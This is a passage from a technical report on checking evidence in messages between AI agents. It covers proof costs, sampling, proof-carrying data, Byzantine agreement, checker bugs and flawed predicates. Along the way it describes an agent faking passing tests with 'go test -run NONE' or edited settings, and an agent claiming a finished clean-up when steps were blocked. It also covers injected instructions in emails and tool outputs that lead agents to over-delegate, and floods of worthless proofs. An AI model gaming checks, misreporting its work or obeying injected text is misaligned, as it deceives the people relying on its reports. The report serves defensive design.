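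The search may also fail, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in a third of the Merlin-Bench cases that used Lean, Dafny or DRAT. Suppose an attempt costs 50 cents and succeeds two times in three. If attempts were independent, a proof would cost 75 cents on average, and the first three attempts would all fail one time in 27. But a model that has failed on a theorem once is more likely to fail on it again. The average therefore doesn't show that, for some claims, the sender can spend any amount without getting a proof.

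A's failure to find a proof before the deadline isn't evidence that the claim is false. B needs a rule for this case before it arises. B might refuse the request, ask a person, or accept another kind of evidence. Sometimes a narrower claim is enough. If A can't prove that its scheduling program never produces an overlap, B can still check today's schedule by comparing neighbouring jobs.

Operators can often avoid the deadline by proving the general claim about the program before deploying it. The proof search may then take all night, and the agents can rely on the result for every later message until somebody changes the program.

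### The delay in a chain of five agents

Suppose five agents work in sequence, so four messages pass between them. Each message carries new evidence, and each receiver checks it before doing anything else. Every agent has the hardware from the table and a 1 Gbit/s connection.

| Evidence in each message | Delay per message | Delay over four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two 32-bit range proofs | 12.4 ms to make, 2 ms to check | About 58 ms |
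| New signed records | 1 s to wait, 1 ms to check | About 4 s |
| Sable proof for 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s to make, 1.1 s to send, 18.8 s to check | About 7.5 minutes |

A person waiting for an answer wouldn't notice the first delay, might find the second annoying, and wouldn't accept the third in most conversations. The four proofs would cost 26 cents.

The agents can shorten the wait by continuing to work while the proofs are being made. If only the last agent does something irreversible, such as paying out money, only that agent has to wait. If the earlier proofs are ready by then, the remaining delay is the 112 seconds for the last proof. But if the proof for the first message fails, all the work built on that message is wasted.

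### Combining proofs or making them at another time

Combining several statements into one proof mainly saves space and checking time. Gopalakrishna's combined proof for sixteen 64-bit numbers is 928 bytes long, while sixteen separate proofs take up 10,752 bytes. Checking the combined proof takes 13.7 ms instead of 28.5 ms. Making it takes about 173 ms, only slightly less than the 184 ms for sixteen separate proofs.

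When sixteen statements share one combined proof, the first has to wait for the sixteenth. If one arrives every second, that wait is 15 seconds, far longer than the few milliseconds saved by combining them. If one of the statements is false, the sender can't make a valid combined proof and has to remove the false one and start again. The log also becomes less detailed, because it contains one check instead of sixteen.

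Combining saves more in proofs of inference because much of the work on the weights is the same for every text. Sable proves four texts of 4,096 tokens together in 253 seconds, compared with 370 seconds separately, and the price per text falls from 6.4 to 4.4 cents. But each customer waits more than four minutes for a proof that could have been ready in a minute and a half.

PCM's one-second wait comes from saving work in a similar way. Each checkpoint covers all the records written since the previous one, so the signer doesn't have to sign each record separately.

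Another option is to make the proof after the message. In zk-MCP, agents prove facts about a session once it is over, and Jing and Qi report that verification overhead is below 4.14% of total communication costs. FlashProve-Next also generates its proofs in the background after the customer receives the reply. This works for bills, audits and reversible actions, but it doesn't protect B from paying out $120 that it can't get back.

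An agent can also make proofs before it needs them if the gateway issues nonces in advance, but the facts may change in the meantime. For example, a range proof made in the morning does not cover an order that the customer enlarged at noon.

### Checking a random sample

If B checks each message with a probability of 5%, and the check catches every false message it looks at, the chance that B misses all of k false messages is

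0.95ᵏ.

| False messages | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 59 | 4.8% |
| 90 | 1.0% |

If ten of 1,000 messages are false and B instead checks exactly 50 of the 1,000, it misses all ten false messages 59.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% before.

Sampling is therefore good at exposing a sender that cheats all the time, such as a provider that serves a cheaper model to everyone, but it is poor protection against a single large fraud. B can check every request above a certain amount and sample the rest. B has to choose the sample after A has sent the message, in a way that A can't predict.

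A receiver that has its own copy of the model can check parts of a reply without a cryptographic proof. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes that other agents rerun random segments and compare the tokens. With Llama 3 on an Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada, generating a 792-token reply took 32.13 seconds, and regenerating its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds. The agents need identical hardware and software, because otherwise an honest reply might not match.

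Chong and colleagues give a formula for sharing this work. If f of n segments are false, and q agents each check r different segments, the chance that they all miss is

(C(n − f, r) / C(n, r))^q

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n. Suppose a reply has 20 segments, 2 of them false, and five agents check three segments each. They miss both false segments 18.8% of the time. A single agent that checks 15 different segments does the same amount of work but misses both only 5.3% of the time, because the five agents choose independently and often check the same segments. Sharing the work saves each agent time and avoids dependence on one checker, but it makes the checking less efficient overall.

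FlashProve-Next samples pieces of a computation, and it needs more samples when the receiver wants to catch smaller faults. The standard version needs 315 samples to catch providers that get half of the computation wrong and 2,073 to catch those that get a tenth of it wrong. Making the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work with the larger sample.

### How costly checks let a sender overload a receiver

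A sender can attach worthless proofs to waste the receiver's time. Checking a Sable proof occupies a processor core for almost 19 seconds. Making one takes 92 seconds, but an attacker can instead alter an old proof in a part that the checker reaches late. Each proof is 141 MB, so a 60 Mbit/s connection would be enough to keep one core constantly busy.

An attacker can overload a checker even with small proofs. One core can check about 980 range proofs per second, but each is only 608 bytes long, so sending that many takes less than 5 Mbit/s. Logical proofs can be worse, because their length doesn't limit the time needed to check them. In Lean, for example, a few lines can make the checker carry out an enormous calculation.

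B can protect itself with a few ordinary measures:

- It checks the cheapest things first, such as the size of the message, the sender's identity and whether it issued the nonce.
- It stops any check that exceeds a fixed limit on time or memory.
- It gives each sender a quota, which helps only if a sender can't easily create new identities.
- It spreads the checks over several machines. Gopalakrishna notes that any copy of his gateway with the right public key can check any proof.

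When B has more messages than it can check, it has to delay or refuse some of them. If it accepted them unchecked, an attacker could flood it with junk and then send the false refund request. Honest customers therefore wait longer for their refunds during an attack, but B doesn't pay false claims.

### When a check is worth its cost

B should check a claim when

p × c × L > K

where p is the chance that the claim is false, c is the share of false claims that the check catches, L is the loss if B acts on a false claim, and K is the cost of the check, including delay.

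For the $120 refund, suppose one request in 1,000 is false, PCM's check catches 90% of the false ones, and B can't recover the money. The check then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × $120, or 10.8 cents, per request. A millisecond of computing costs almost nothing. If a second of waiting costs the company 0.1 cents, the check is clearly worthwhile, and it would still be worthwhile if only one request in 100,000 were false.

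This leaves out honest requests that fail the check. In Ghosh's main test group, the checkers flagged or rejected 14 of 83 honest messages. If an employee has to review each of these for $1, the average cost is 17 cents per request, more than the check saves. Twelve of the 14 came from agents that hadn't asked the checker to compare the approval with the request. If agents always ask, only two remain, and the cost falls to 2.4 cents. B's checker would then be worth using for the refund. The share of honest requests that fail will be different in practice than in a benchmark, so a company should measure it before relying on the result.

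At a total cost of 2.5 cents, the check pays for itself on refunds above about $28. B should still check some smaller refunds, because if senders learn that B never checks a $25 refund, they will soon send more false requests for $25, and p will rise.

However, B shouldn't ask for a proof of inference here. The proof catches a provider that secretly used another model, but not a model misled by an injected email. If one false request in 100 comes from a switched model, the proof saves 0.001 × 0.01 × $120, or 0.12 cents, on average. It costs 6.4 cents and adds nearly two minutes of delay.

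Checking only 5% of requests reduces both the savings and the cost to 5%, so sampling doesn't change the comparison for a single message. It becomes useful when a caught lie has further consequences. Suppose a dishonest operator gains $120 from each false request that passes and loses a deposit whenever B catches one. If B checks 5% of requests and the check always works, cheating is unprofitable once the deposit exceeds 0.95 × $120 / 0.05, or $2,280. The deposit only deters operators who weigh gains and losses, so it won't stop a language model from following an instruction hidden in an email.

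The company pays to write the predicate only once, so that cost should be calculated separately. If the check saves 10.8 cents per refund and costs 2.5 cents, the company gains 8.3 cents each time. At that rate, it recovers a $1,000 preparation cost after about 12,000 refunds of this size. A company that handles a few hundred a year would do better to have an employee approve each refund directly in the payment system.

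## Does the guarantee survive when messages pass through many agents?

A guarantee can survive a long chain of agents if each agent proves that its message follows from the messages it received. The last receiver can then check the entire history with one short proof. This works for rules that an agent can follow using only the information it has. It fails for rules about several agents at once, such as a shared budget, because two agents can each make a payment with a valid proof and together exceed the budget.

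Forwarding the original evidence often doesn't work. Gopalakrishna's proofs name the sender and the receiver, so agent C can't use a proof that A made for B. He suggests that each agent in a chain request and check a new proof from the agent before it, but C must then rely on the log for what happened between A and B. B also rarely forwards A's message unchanged. If B adds A's figure to its own, C needs to know that B added correctly.

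### Proving that each message follows from earlier ones

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987) how a group can compute a result from everyone's secret inputs without a trusted party, revealing nothing beyond the result.

Suppose agents A, B and C plan refunds of $120, $300 and $80 and want to know only the total. In a simple method, each agent splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it modulo 1,000. It keeps one and encrypts and sends the other two.

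| Secret figure | Number A gets | Number B gets | Number C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 120 | 700 | 35 | 385 |
| B's 300 | 412 | 90 | 798 |
| C's 80 | 55 | 643 | 382 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 167 | 768 | 565 |

The agents publish the three sums, which add up to 500 modulo 1,000. But if C publishes 465 instead of 565, the total becomes 400 and nobody notices.

Goldreich and colleagues prevent this kind of cheating, for any computation, in three steps:

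1. Each agent commits to its input and shares it among the group so that any majority can reconstruct it, but no minority can guess even one bit better than by chance.
2. The group gives each agent encrypted random bits. The agent can read its own, any majority can recover them, and no minority can predict them.
3. With every message, the agent attaches a zero-knowledge proof that an honest agent with the same input, random bits and incoming messages would have sent exactly this message.

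C can make this proof for 565 but not for 465. The random bits have to come from the group because an agent that picks its own could pick bits that help it cheat. For example, one part of the method lets an agent read one of two secret bits. The agent sends two numbers and should be able to unlock only one of them. If it prepares both numbers so that it can unlock them, it can read both bits.

The proofs leave each agent free to choose its input. A can enter 0 instead of 120 and still follow every rule, because the method defines A's input as whatever A committed to.

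An agent can also refuse to take part. If fewer than half of the agents are dishonest, an agent gains nothing by stopping after the first two steps, because the others reconstruct its input and random bits and compute its remaining messages themselves. If half or more are dishonest, they can stop the computation. Goldreich's summary, *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, adds that the honest agents detect this, and that the dishonest agents can't base the decision to stop on the honest agents' inputs.

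The method suits a fixed group whose members all take part and can read every message, but agents on the internet often don't know in advance who will use their results.

### One proof for the whole history

Chiesa and Tromer (2010), in *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*, proposed a method that adds no messages between agents. The system's designer writes a *compliance predicate* R, which tests one step of the work:

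R(incoming messages, program and local data, outgoing message) = accept or reject.

A history is compliant if R accepts every step in it. Each message carries a short proof that it is the result of a compliant history.

Suppose A, B and C each add one refund to a batch, and D pays the whole batch. Each message has the form (k, t), where k is the number of refunds so far and t is their total in dollars. The batch starts at (0, 0). R accepts a step from (k, t) to (k + 1, t + a) if the added refund a is a whole number from 0 to 200.

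| Agent | Receives | Adds | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 120 | (1, 120) with proof π₁ |
| B | (1, 120) with π₁ | 60 | (2, 180) with proof π₂ |
| C | (2, 180) with π₂ | 150 | (3, 330) with proof π₃ |

To make π₂, B proves that it has a message whose proof the checker accepts, and that adding one permitted refund to that message gives (2, 180). C makes π₃ the same way from B's message. D checks only π₃ and doesn't need to see the earlier messages or contact A or B. After a thousand steps, the proof would be about as long as π₃, because the effect of past work on proof size shrinks so quickly.

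Proof-carrying data covers one particular past history, unlike proof-carrying code, which covers every future run of a program. Chiesa and Tromer note that a designer can combine the two by having R check that each message came from a program with a valid safety proof.

### What D learns about the history

If no compliant history ends in a given message, a cheater with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of making an accepted proof for it. For example, C can't realistically produce an accepted proof for (3, 650), because three refunds of at most $200 can't add up to $650.

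When D accepts (3, 330), it learns that some compliant history produces that state. The refunds might have been 120, 60 and 150, or 110 each. D doesn't learn whether the company owed anyone this money. R tests only whether A's 120 lies between 0 and 200, so a false input within that range passes through the whole chain with valid proofs.

D doesn't learn that A and B took part. C could invent two refunds of $200, add one of $100, make all three proofs itself and send (3, 500) with a valid proof. To prevent this, the designer can change R so that each refund needs a signature from a different authorised agent.

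Proving that a compliant history exists isn't enough when the history includes signatures, because for every possible amount, some string of bits would pass the check as A's signature, even if A never signed that amount. Chiesa and Tromer therefore prove a stronger property, called *proof of knowledge*, which means that one can extract a complete compliant history from any program that makes accepted proofs. So C must have had A's signature when it made the proof.

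### How one proof can cover another

The basic idea is to treat the checker as part of the computation. B runs a program that checks π₁ and then applies R to B's own step, and π₂ is a proof that this program accepted.

These proofs are much shorter than the computations they cover, so for a false claim there will usually be some string that the checker wrongly accepts, though nobody can feasibly find it. A proof that an accepted π₁ exists would therefore give almost no evidence that A's claim is true, so B has to prove that it actually had π₁.

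This has to remain true over many steps. If each additional agent doubled the work of extracting the history, a chain of 100 agents would multiply the work by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the security argument would no longer apply to real attackers. In Chiesa and Tromer's construction, each agent adds to the work instead of multiplying it.

The random challenges cause another problem. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the sender computes its challenge with a hash function, which the usual security argument treats as a perfectly random function that everyone can consult. No program computes such a function, so a proof about a program can't include it. One can use a real hash function instead, but then the security argument no longer covers the result.

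Chiesa and Tromer solve this with a *signature card*, a small device that each sender uses. Given some data x, the card returns a random number r and a signature on both. The sender takes its challenge from the card, and the receiver only has to check the signature, which an ordinary program can do. The card also signs the private data behind each proof, including any earlier proofs, so the sender can't make a proof without having this data. Each proof takes four requests to the card.

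Using the card enlarges the trusted base. Everyone has to trust the card's manufacturer, and anyone who extracted the signing key could forge proofs. The 2010 construction also isn't zero-knowledge, so it doesn't guarantee that D learns nothing about A's $120.

### Folding claims together

Later systems need much less computation to check one proof inside another. *Proof-Carrying Data without Succinct Arguments* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2020) showed that the individual proofs don't have to be short if agents can collect the slow part of the checks and do it later. *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, 2021) introduced *folding*, which merges two claims of the same form into one. Apart from a negligible chance of error, the merged claim is true only if both original claims are true.

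Suppose the claims are 3 × 4 = 12 and 2 × 5 = 10. To merge them, we first write each in the looser form a × b = u × c + e, where u starts at 1 and e at 0.

1. The sender computes T = 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 − 12 − 10 = 1 and commits to it.
2. The receiver, or a hash, picks a random number r, say 7.
3. Adding 7 times the second claim to the first gives a = 3 + 14 = 17, b = 4 + 35 = 39, c = 12 + 70 = 82 and u = 1 + 7 = 8. The value of e is rT = 7.

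The merged claim is correct, since 17 × 39 and 8 × 82 + 7 both equal 663. If the second claim were 2 × 5 = 11, the merged claim would hold for at most two values of r, whatever T the sender chose. When r is drawn from a huge range, the sender has almost no chance of getting one of those values.

In Nova, each step of a computation becomes a set of claims like these, and the sender folds them into one running claim. The next step only has to confirm that the folding was correct, which takes much less work than checking a full proof. Someone proves the running claim once, at the end. Commitments that can be added together, such as Pedersen commitments, let the checker merge claims without seeing the numbers in them.

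Nova covers a single chain in which every step applies the same function. *HyperNova* presents a scheme that can fold several claims at once, which makes it easier to handle an agent that combines messages from several others. The scheme also folds in random values to hide the data. Without them, the next agent might learn something from the merged numbers it receives.

### When a sender tells two receivers different things

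A valid proof about one history doesn't show what the sender told anyone else. Chiesa and Tromer deliberately limit R to one step, because later steps haven't happened yet and it's possible that nobody remembers the earlier ones. They treat agreement among all parties as a separate problem.

Suppose agent A tells agents B, C and D whether to "pay" or "hold" a batch of refunds, and all three must do the same thing. A sends a signed "pay" message to B and C and a signed "hold" message to D, and each message is valid.

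Lamport, Shostak and Pease gave a solution in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their signed-message algorithm, each agent adds its signature to every new instruction it receives and forwards the signed message to the agents that haven't signed it. A message that arrives in round k must carry k signatures. At the end, an agent that has seen exactly one instruction follows it. An agent that has seen several, or none, takes a default action, which here is "hold".

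In the example, suppose A and D are both dishonest, and D shows its "hold" message only to B.

| After round | Instructions B has seen | Instructions C has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay | Pay |
| 2 | Pay, hold | Pay |
| 3 | Pay, hold | Pay, hold |

If the agents stopped after round 2, B would hold and C would pay. In round 3, B forwards "hold" to C with the signatures of A, D and B, so B and C both hold. If up to f agents may be dishonest, f + 1 rounds are enough for the honest agents to agree, because an instruction that arrives in the last round carries f + 1 signatures. At least one of them is from an honest agent, which has also sent the instruction to the others.

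Without signatures, D could lie about what A had told it, and more than two thirds of the agents would have to be honest. With signatures, the method works for any number of dishonest agents, and B and C end up with two contradictory statements signed by A. The method requires that messages between honest agents arrive within a known time. It also guarantees only that the agents agree, so if A is honest but mistaken, everyone follows the same mistaken instruction.

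Goldreich and colleagues also depend on this kind of agreement. Their method assumes that everyone can read every message, and they suggest using Byzantine agreement where this isn't possible.

Trusted hardware can make conflicting statements easier to detect. Chiesa and Tromer mention two such systems, A2M and TrInc. TrInc's device numbers each message it signs and never reuses a number. If A sends message 7 to B and message 8 to C, C can see that it has missed message 7.

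### When two valid payments exceed one budget

In Gopalakrishna's trading example, the predicate applies to one order at a time, so two orders for $7.35 million each would both pass the $10 million limit even though they total $14.7 million. PCM's rule that each grant must be narrower than the one before has the same gap. Two agents with grants of up to $150 each, both derived from one grant of $200, could together request $300.

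A running total solves this only if all the payments belong to one chain. Suppose the budget is $500 and R rejects any total above it. A sends B and C the message that the company has spent nothing so far. Each adds a payment of $300 and makes a valid proof that the total is $300. An agent that later receives both messages can detect the overspending, but by then the company has already spent $600.

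The company could divide the budget among the agents beforehand. If their spending limits add up to at most $500, the agents can't overspend the budget, and each can check its own limit without contacting the others. But if B and C get $250 each, B has to refuse a $300 payment even if C spends nothing.

The agents need shared state to share the budget more flexibly. One service can keep the balance, handle one request at a time and subtract each payment before approving it. The first request for $300 reduces the balance to $200, and the service then refuses the second.

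A shared log can do the same job if it puts all entries in a single order. Each agent records its intended payment, then reads every earlier entry and pays only if the total, including its own payment, is within the budget. An inclusion proof for one entry wouldn't be enough, because the agent needs to see all the earlier entries. Agents also have to record before they read, because if B and C both read the log first, both could see a balance of $500.

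Gopalakrishna reaches a similar conclusion about his gateway. If several copies of it check proofs, each should send a signed receipt to a shared log. Otherwise, a compromised receiver could check a proof, act on it and never record it. The shared log is a bottleneck because entries must wait their turn to be added, so he suggests separate logs for separate parts of a company. However, a budget that covers two parts would then need a shared total again.

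Shared state also takes away one advantage of proof-carrying data. Chiesa and Tromer want agents to be able to work together on a remote island and rejoin the others later. But an agent without a connection can't know whether another agent has already spent the budget, so it has to wait, use an amount set aside for it, or risk overspending.

### Guaranteeing that a conversation can finish

Agents can also get stuck when no message is false, for instance when each is waiting for the other. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prevent this in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* by generating the agents' programs from one description of the whole conversation. The description is based on a message sequence chart, which has a line for each participant and an arrow for each message. The programmer writes down who sends what to whom and which agent makes each decision,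 and a tool called ZipperGen produces a separate program for each agent.

In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. An executor carries out the plan, and an orchestrator collects the result and any review. The executor may finish before the reviewer has started. If the orchestrator took the first message that arrived, it could handle the result too early and be unable to complete the planned sequence. ZipperGen therefore makes the planner tell the orchestrator whether to expect a review. In general, the agent that makes a decision informs every agent that might take part in what follows.

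Bollig and colleagues prove that the generated programs are free of deadlock, meaning that every possible partial run can be extended to a complete one. They checked the proof in Lean. The proof assumes that loops end, and it doesn't cover language model calls that never return. It also doesn't show that each agent will make progress under every schedule.

The programs also preserve the order of events, so a workflow can require alice's approval before a payment. But the theorem assumes that agents run the programs they were given. A compromised agent could pay without waiting for approval, unless the receiver of its request refuses to act without evidence of that approval.

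A language model can also write the workflow. In a small experiment, six models were each given ten tasks that required writing a workflow to divide an arithmetic calculation among three calculator agents. For each task, a model had up to eight attempts to write a workflow that passed ZipperGen's checks.

| Model | Accepted on the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
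| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini and two local Qwen models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong results came from mishandling a rule that the whole answer should be 0 if a division by zero occurred. Some workflows set only the result of the division to 0 and returned −10. The models are older and the test was tiny, so the success rates are little guide to current models. The experiment still illustrates that a workflow can finish without a deadlock and give a wrong answer.

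### Searching protocols for failures

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) looks for failures in the protocols themselves. Zheng and Zhang translate each protocol's documentation into a formal model, then use a *model checker* to explore every state the model can reach. If a state breaks a rule, the checker outputs the steps that led to it.

One of their rules is that an agent may not delegate permissions it doesn't have:

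delegation[A][B] ⊆ original permissions of A.

Suppose agent A may only read orders, but a compromised A grants agent B permission to make payments. If the protocol doesn't prevent this, the model checker will find the sequence. A2A doesn't prevent agents from granting permissions they don't have.

Zheng and Zhang tested five protocols, including MCP and A2A, against eleven rules and found 33 violations. Some violate requirements in a protocol's own specification, while others violate rules that Zheng and Zhang added. A2A's missing limit on delegation violates an added rule, so it is a gap in the protocol's design rather than a failure to implement the standard correctly.

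The paper then models five ways of combining protocols, in which a program called a bridge passes information between them. The models broke 20 of 21 rules. In one case, a malicious instruction in the output of an MCP tool crosses the bridge and leads an A2A agent to delegate more than it should. In another, an action that needs a person's consent under one protocol goes through a second protocol that has no consent step.

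No protocol Zheng and Zhang studied specifies what a bridge must do, so a model of an unrestricted bridge is likely to break many rules. A careful operator could build a safer bridge. Zheng and Zhang call their findings preliminary and are withholding the full sequences while they notify the developers. Their models contain only two or three agents and two permissions. The violations do occur in those models, but a rule that holds for three agents might fail for ten.

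When a bridge turns the output of an MCP tool into an A2A message, it writes a new message that evidence tied to the original doesn't cover. To preserve the guarantee, the bridge has to either send the original along with its evidence or prove that it converted the message correctly, as an agent in a proof-carrying-data system would.

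## Why can a message with a valid proof still be false?

A valid proof shows only that a predicate holds of certain data. To conclude that the message is true, B has to rely on four premises:

1. The checker and the rest of the trusted base worked correctly.
2. The predicate says what the message says.
3. The proof's assumptions and input data are true.
4. Nothing relevant has changed since.

Let p₁ to p₄ be the chances that each premise fails for a message that the checker has accepted. Then

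P(the message is false) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄.

If p₁ is one in a billion, p₂ is 3%, p₃ is 1% and p₄ is 0.5%, up to about 4.5% of accepted messages may be false. Stronger cryptography would hardly change that figure, because it lowers only p₁. These probabilities also depend on the sender, since a dishonest one will look for whichever premise B has neglected. In all ten lies that PCM accepted in Ghosh's benchmark, the fourth premise failed because the code or a file had changed after the recorded event.

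### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its *kernel* within a week. The kernel is the core program that checks each proof, and either bug could make it accept a proof of a false statement. A checker that accepts one such proof can be made to accept any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). To exploit it, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who can do that has simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Lean's developers therefore recommend a separate tool, comparator, for checking proofs that may be dishonest. The first bug did not affect comparator, but Lean reported six days later that the second, which Ramana Kumar discovered, did affect it.

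An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the second bug, but an earlier version had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. *Postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The newest version of nanoda already had a fix.

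A second checker therefore helps only if no single proof can make both accept a false claim, and B has to keep both checkers up to date. B should also store each proof it accepts so it can check old proofs again after a checker is repaired.

Errors outside the kernel can also mislead a receiver. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks next to a nonsensical proof of that theorem. A faulty function for extracting pieces of text caused this, but the kernel was sound.

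Software for cryptographic proofs has similar faults. Programmers usually write the predicate in a special language, and a toolchain turns it into equations that the sender's hidden data must satisfy. If the toolchain leaves out an equation, a dishonest sender can make a valid proof with data that violates the original predicate. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested four such toolchains by feeding them wrong hidden values and found 13 bugs. Seven affected soundness, and the developers have fixed six of those.

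Developers can formally verify these programs, but the verification software may also have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular automatic solver. Before TBTL fixed it, the error could have invalidated the verification of programs for zero-knowledge proofs.

*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, an article that bumbledraven shared on the forum Hacker News in 2026, describes a case in which both the first and the second premise failed. One bug was a memory error in the C++ software that runs Lean programs. The proofs assumed that this software was correct. The other bug let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out.

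### When a machine's owner can forge its attestation

An attestation can be false if someone has obtained the key that signs it. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected parts of Intel and AMD server processors. All three require physical access to the machine, but the equipment costs less than $1,000. On some Intel machines, WireTap and TEE.fail could recover the key that signs attestations. Someone with that key can attest that an approved program read the order when a different program did, and B's checker will accept the signature.

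Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. This is a problem for agents when A's operator owns the machine, because the party with the easiest physical access is then the one B doesn't want to have to trust. An attestation is better evidence when an independent data centre runs the machine, although B must then trust the data centre too.

### When the predicate says less than the message

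Suppose A claims that the refund tests passed. In PCM, the predicate for this claim is that a certain test command ran and reported success. Some test commands report success without running any tests. For example, "go test -run NONE" runs only tests with NONE in their names, and usually there aren't any. If A has an honest executor run this command, the checker will classify the claim as proven. A can also edit a settings file so that the usual command skips the important tests.

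Ghosh therefore requires B to compare the command with a list of commands that B accepts, which stops the first trick. To stop the second, the executor has to run the tests with settings that A can't change.

A predicate can be too weak even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a benchmark that rewarded an agent's program even though it violated a condition stated in the task. The system that detected this uses language models in six roles to extract claims and examine the evidence, with an ordinary program coordinating them. It saved a test that demonstrates the violation. The test is more useful to B than a model's opinion because B can run it.

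A certificate may also cover only the steps that an agent carried out. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), an agent doing a clean-up tries to delete a file that the user's policy doesn't let it touch. The checker blocks the deletion but lets permitted steps go ahead, and the certificate shows that every completed step was allowed. If the agent then reports that it finished the whole clean-up, the report is false even though the certificate is valid. The system also lists the blocked steps, so B should check that this list is empty before treating the job as complete.

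### When two programs read one address differently

An exact predicate can still be ambiguous if programs read the same data differently. Ghosh found an example in the internet address 0127.0.0.1. Some programs treat the first number as base 8 because of its leading zero, and read it as 87 (64 + 16 + 7). Others ignore the zero and read it as 127.

When an agent on a Mac requested this address, the Mac connected to 127.0.0.1, its own address. An early version of PCM's checker read the same record as 87.0.0.1. A could therefore give a valid proof that it had contacted a computer it had never contacted, and seven lies in the first benchmark run passed this way.

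Web addresses cause similar trouble. A browser reads http://a.example\@b.example/ as pointing to a.example, while other common software reads it as pointing to b.example. PCM's checker now accepts an address as proof only if it has a simple form that all the relevant programs read the same way. Otherwise, the checker treats the claim as unproven and returns instructions for rewriting the address. This restriction is one reason PCM did so badly on true messages with unusual spellings.

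### Turning a sentence into a predicate

Lean's kernel checks a proof against a given statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) points out that the kernel offers no protection if a person or an AI tool has written the wrong statement.

Suppose someone writes "the refund is within the $200 limit" as

20000 − amount ≥ 0,

using Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0. Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean. For a refund of $500, the left side is 20000 − 50000 = 0, so the condition holds. In fact, every refund satisfies it. The correct predicate is amount ≤ 20000.

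*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) used automatic checks to search published Lean benchmarks for mistakes of this kind. The checks produced 4,833 warnings and 399 proven problems, some in specifications that were impossible to satisfy or true for trivial reasons. The search covered several versions of the benchmarks, and many warnings may be false alarms, so these figures aren't an error rate.

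*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean and found flaws in 81 of the 161 entries. Language models helped find them by writing their own specifications and trying to prove these equivalent to the benchmark's. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of the 81 flawed entries, with 8 false alarms among the other 80. Kimi flagged 62, with one false alarm. The list of flaws came from runs of a third model, Claude, so it may omit flaws that all three models missed.

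In seven runs, a model proved its specification equivalent to the benchmark's flawed one. Three of the model's specifications repeated the benchmark's mistake, and two reused a faulty piece of the benchmark's code. In the other two runs, the equivalence was trivial because no program could satisfy either specification for certain inputs. Two formal statements can therefore be equivalent and both be wrong, especially if one author has seen the other's work.

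People also find this kind of translation hard. In *ReForm* (2025), Guoxin Chen and colleagues reported that even human experts made errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of cases when translating mathematics into formal statements. Sam Bayless and colleagues (2025) built a system for the narrower task of testing whether a sentence agrees with a written policy. They reported more than 99% soundness, meaning that the system very rarely called an invalid sentence valid. When accuracy matters most, it translates the sentence several times and tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. Its accuracy still depends on how well the policy itself was translated, and people can help write and review that translation beforehand.

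A checked proof may be available long before anyone has confirmed what it proves. Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that in October 2026 OpenAI published many formal proofs with its AI-written mathematics, in a catalogue that lists its review status as unchecked.

### Who should write the predicate

Having B's governance team write the predicate keeps A from choosing a loose one and reduces the number of translations. If A's model formalises each sentence as it writes it, it could make a new mistake in every message. The governance team can instead write one predicate for all refunds, which people can review carefully before anyone relies on it. They should also test it on cases that ought to fail, since a single test with a $500 refund would expose the subtraction mistake.

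A mistake that gets through this review will affect every refund, so the team still has to monitor the results and correct the predicate when necessary.

B also has to be careful about what its own language model reads. A PCM message can include ordinary text next to its claims. The signer signs this text, but no evidence supports it. A could attach a proven claim about a test run and add, "The refund code is safe and alice wants you to hurry." Ghosh recommends checking the message before the model sees it and labelling each claim as proven or as asserted by the sender. It would be safer still if B's program wrote its own sentence for the proven claim, such as "This test command succeeded at 10:02."

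### Where did the hidden figure come from?

If the order database lists order 81 at $1,200 but A commits to $120, A can still make a valid range proof that the amount is below $200.

The simplest remedy Gopalakrishna considers is to run the prover program next to the database and have the database's owner sign the commitment, so that the agent never handles the amount. If a remote receiver needs to know which program read the amount, he proposes running the prover in an *enclave*, a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. The hardware can attest to a *measurement* of the program, a hash that changes if the program changes.

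Sending an attestation alongside a proof isn't enough, because A could combine a genuine attestation with a proof about another number. Gopalakrishna therefore ties each to the other:

1. The gateway issues one nonce for both the proof and the attestation.
2. The program in the enclave reads the amount and computes the commitment C.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that includes a hash of C, the predicate's name and version, the nonce and the requested action.
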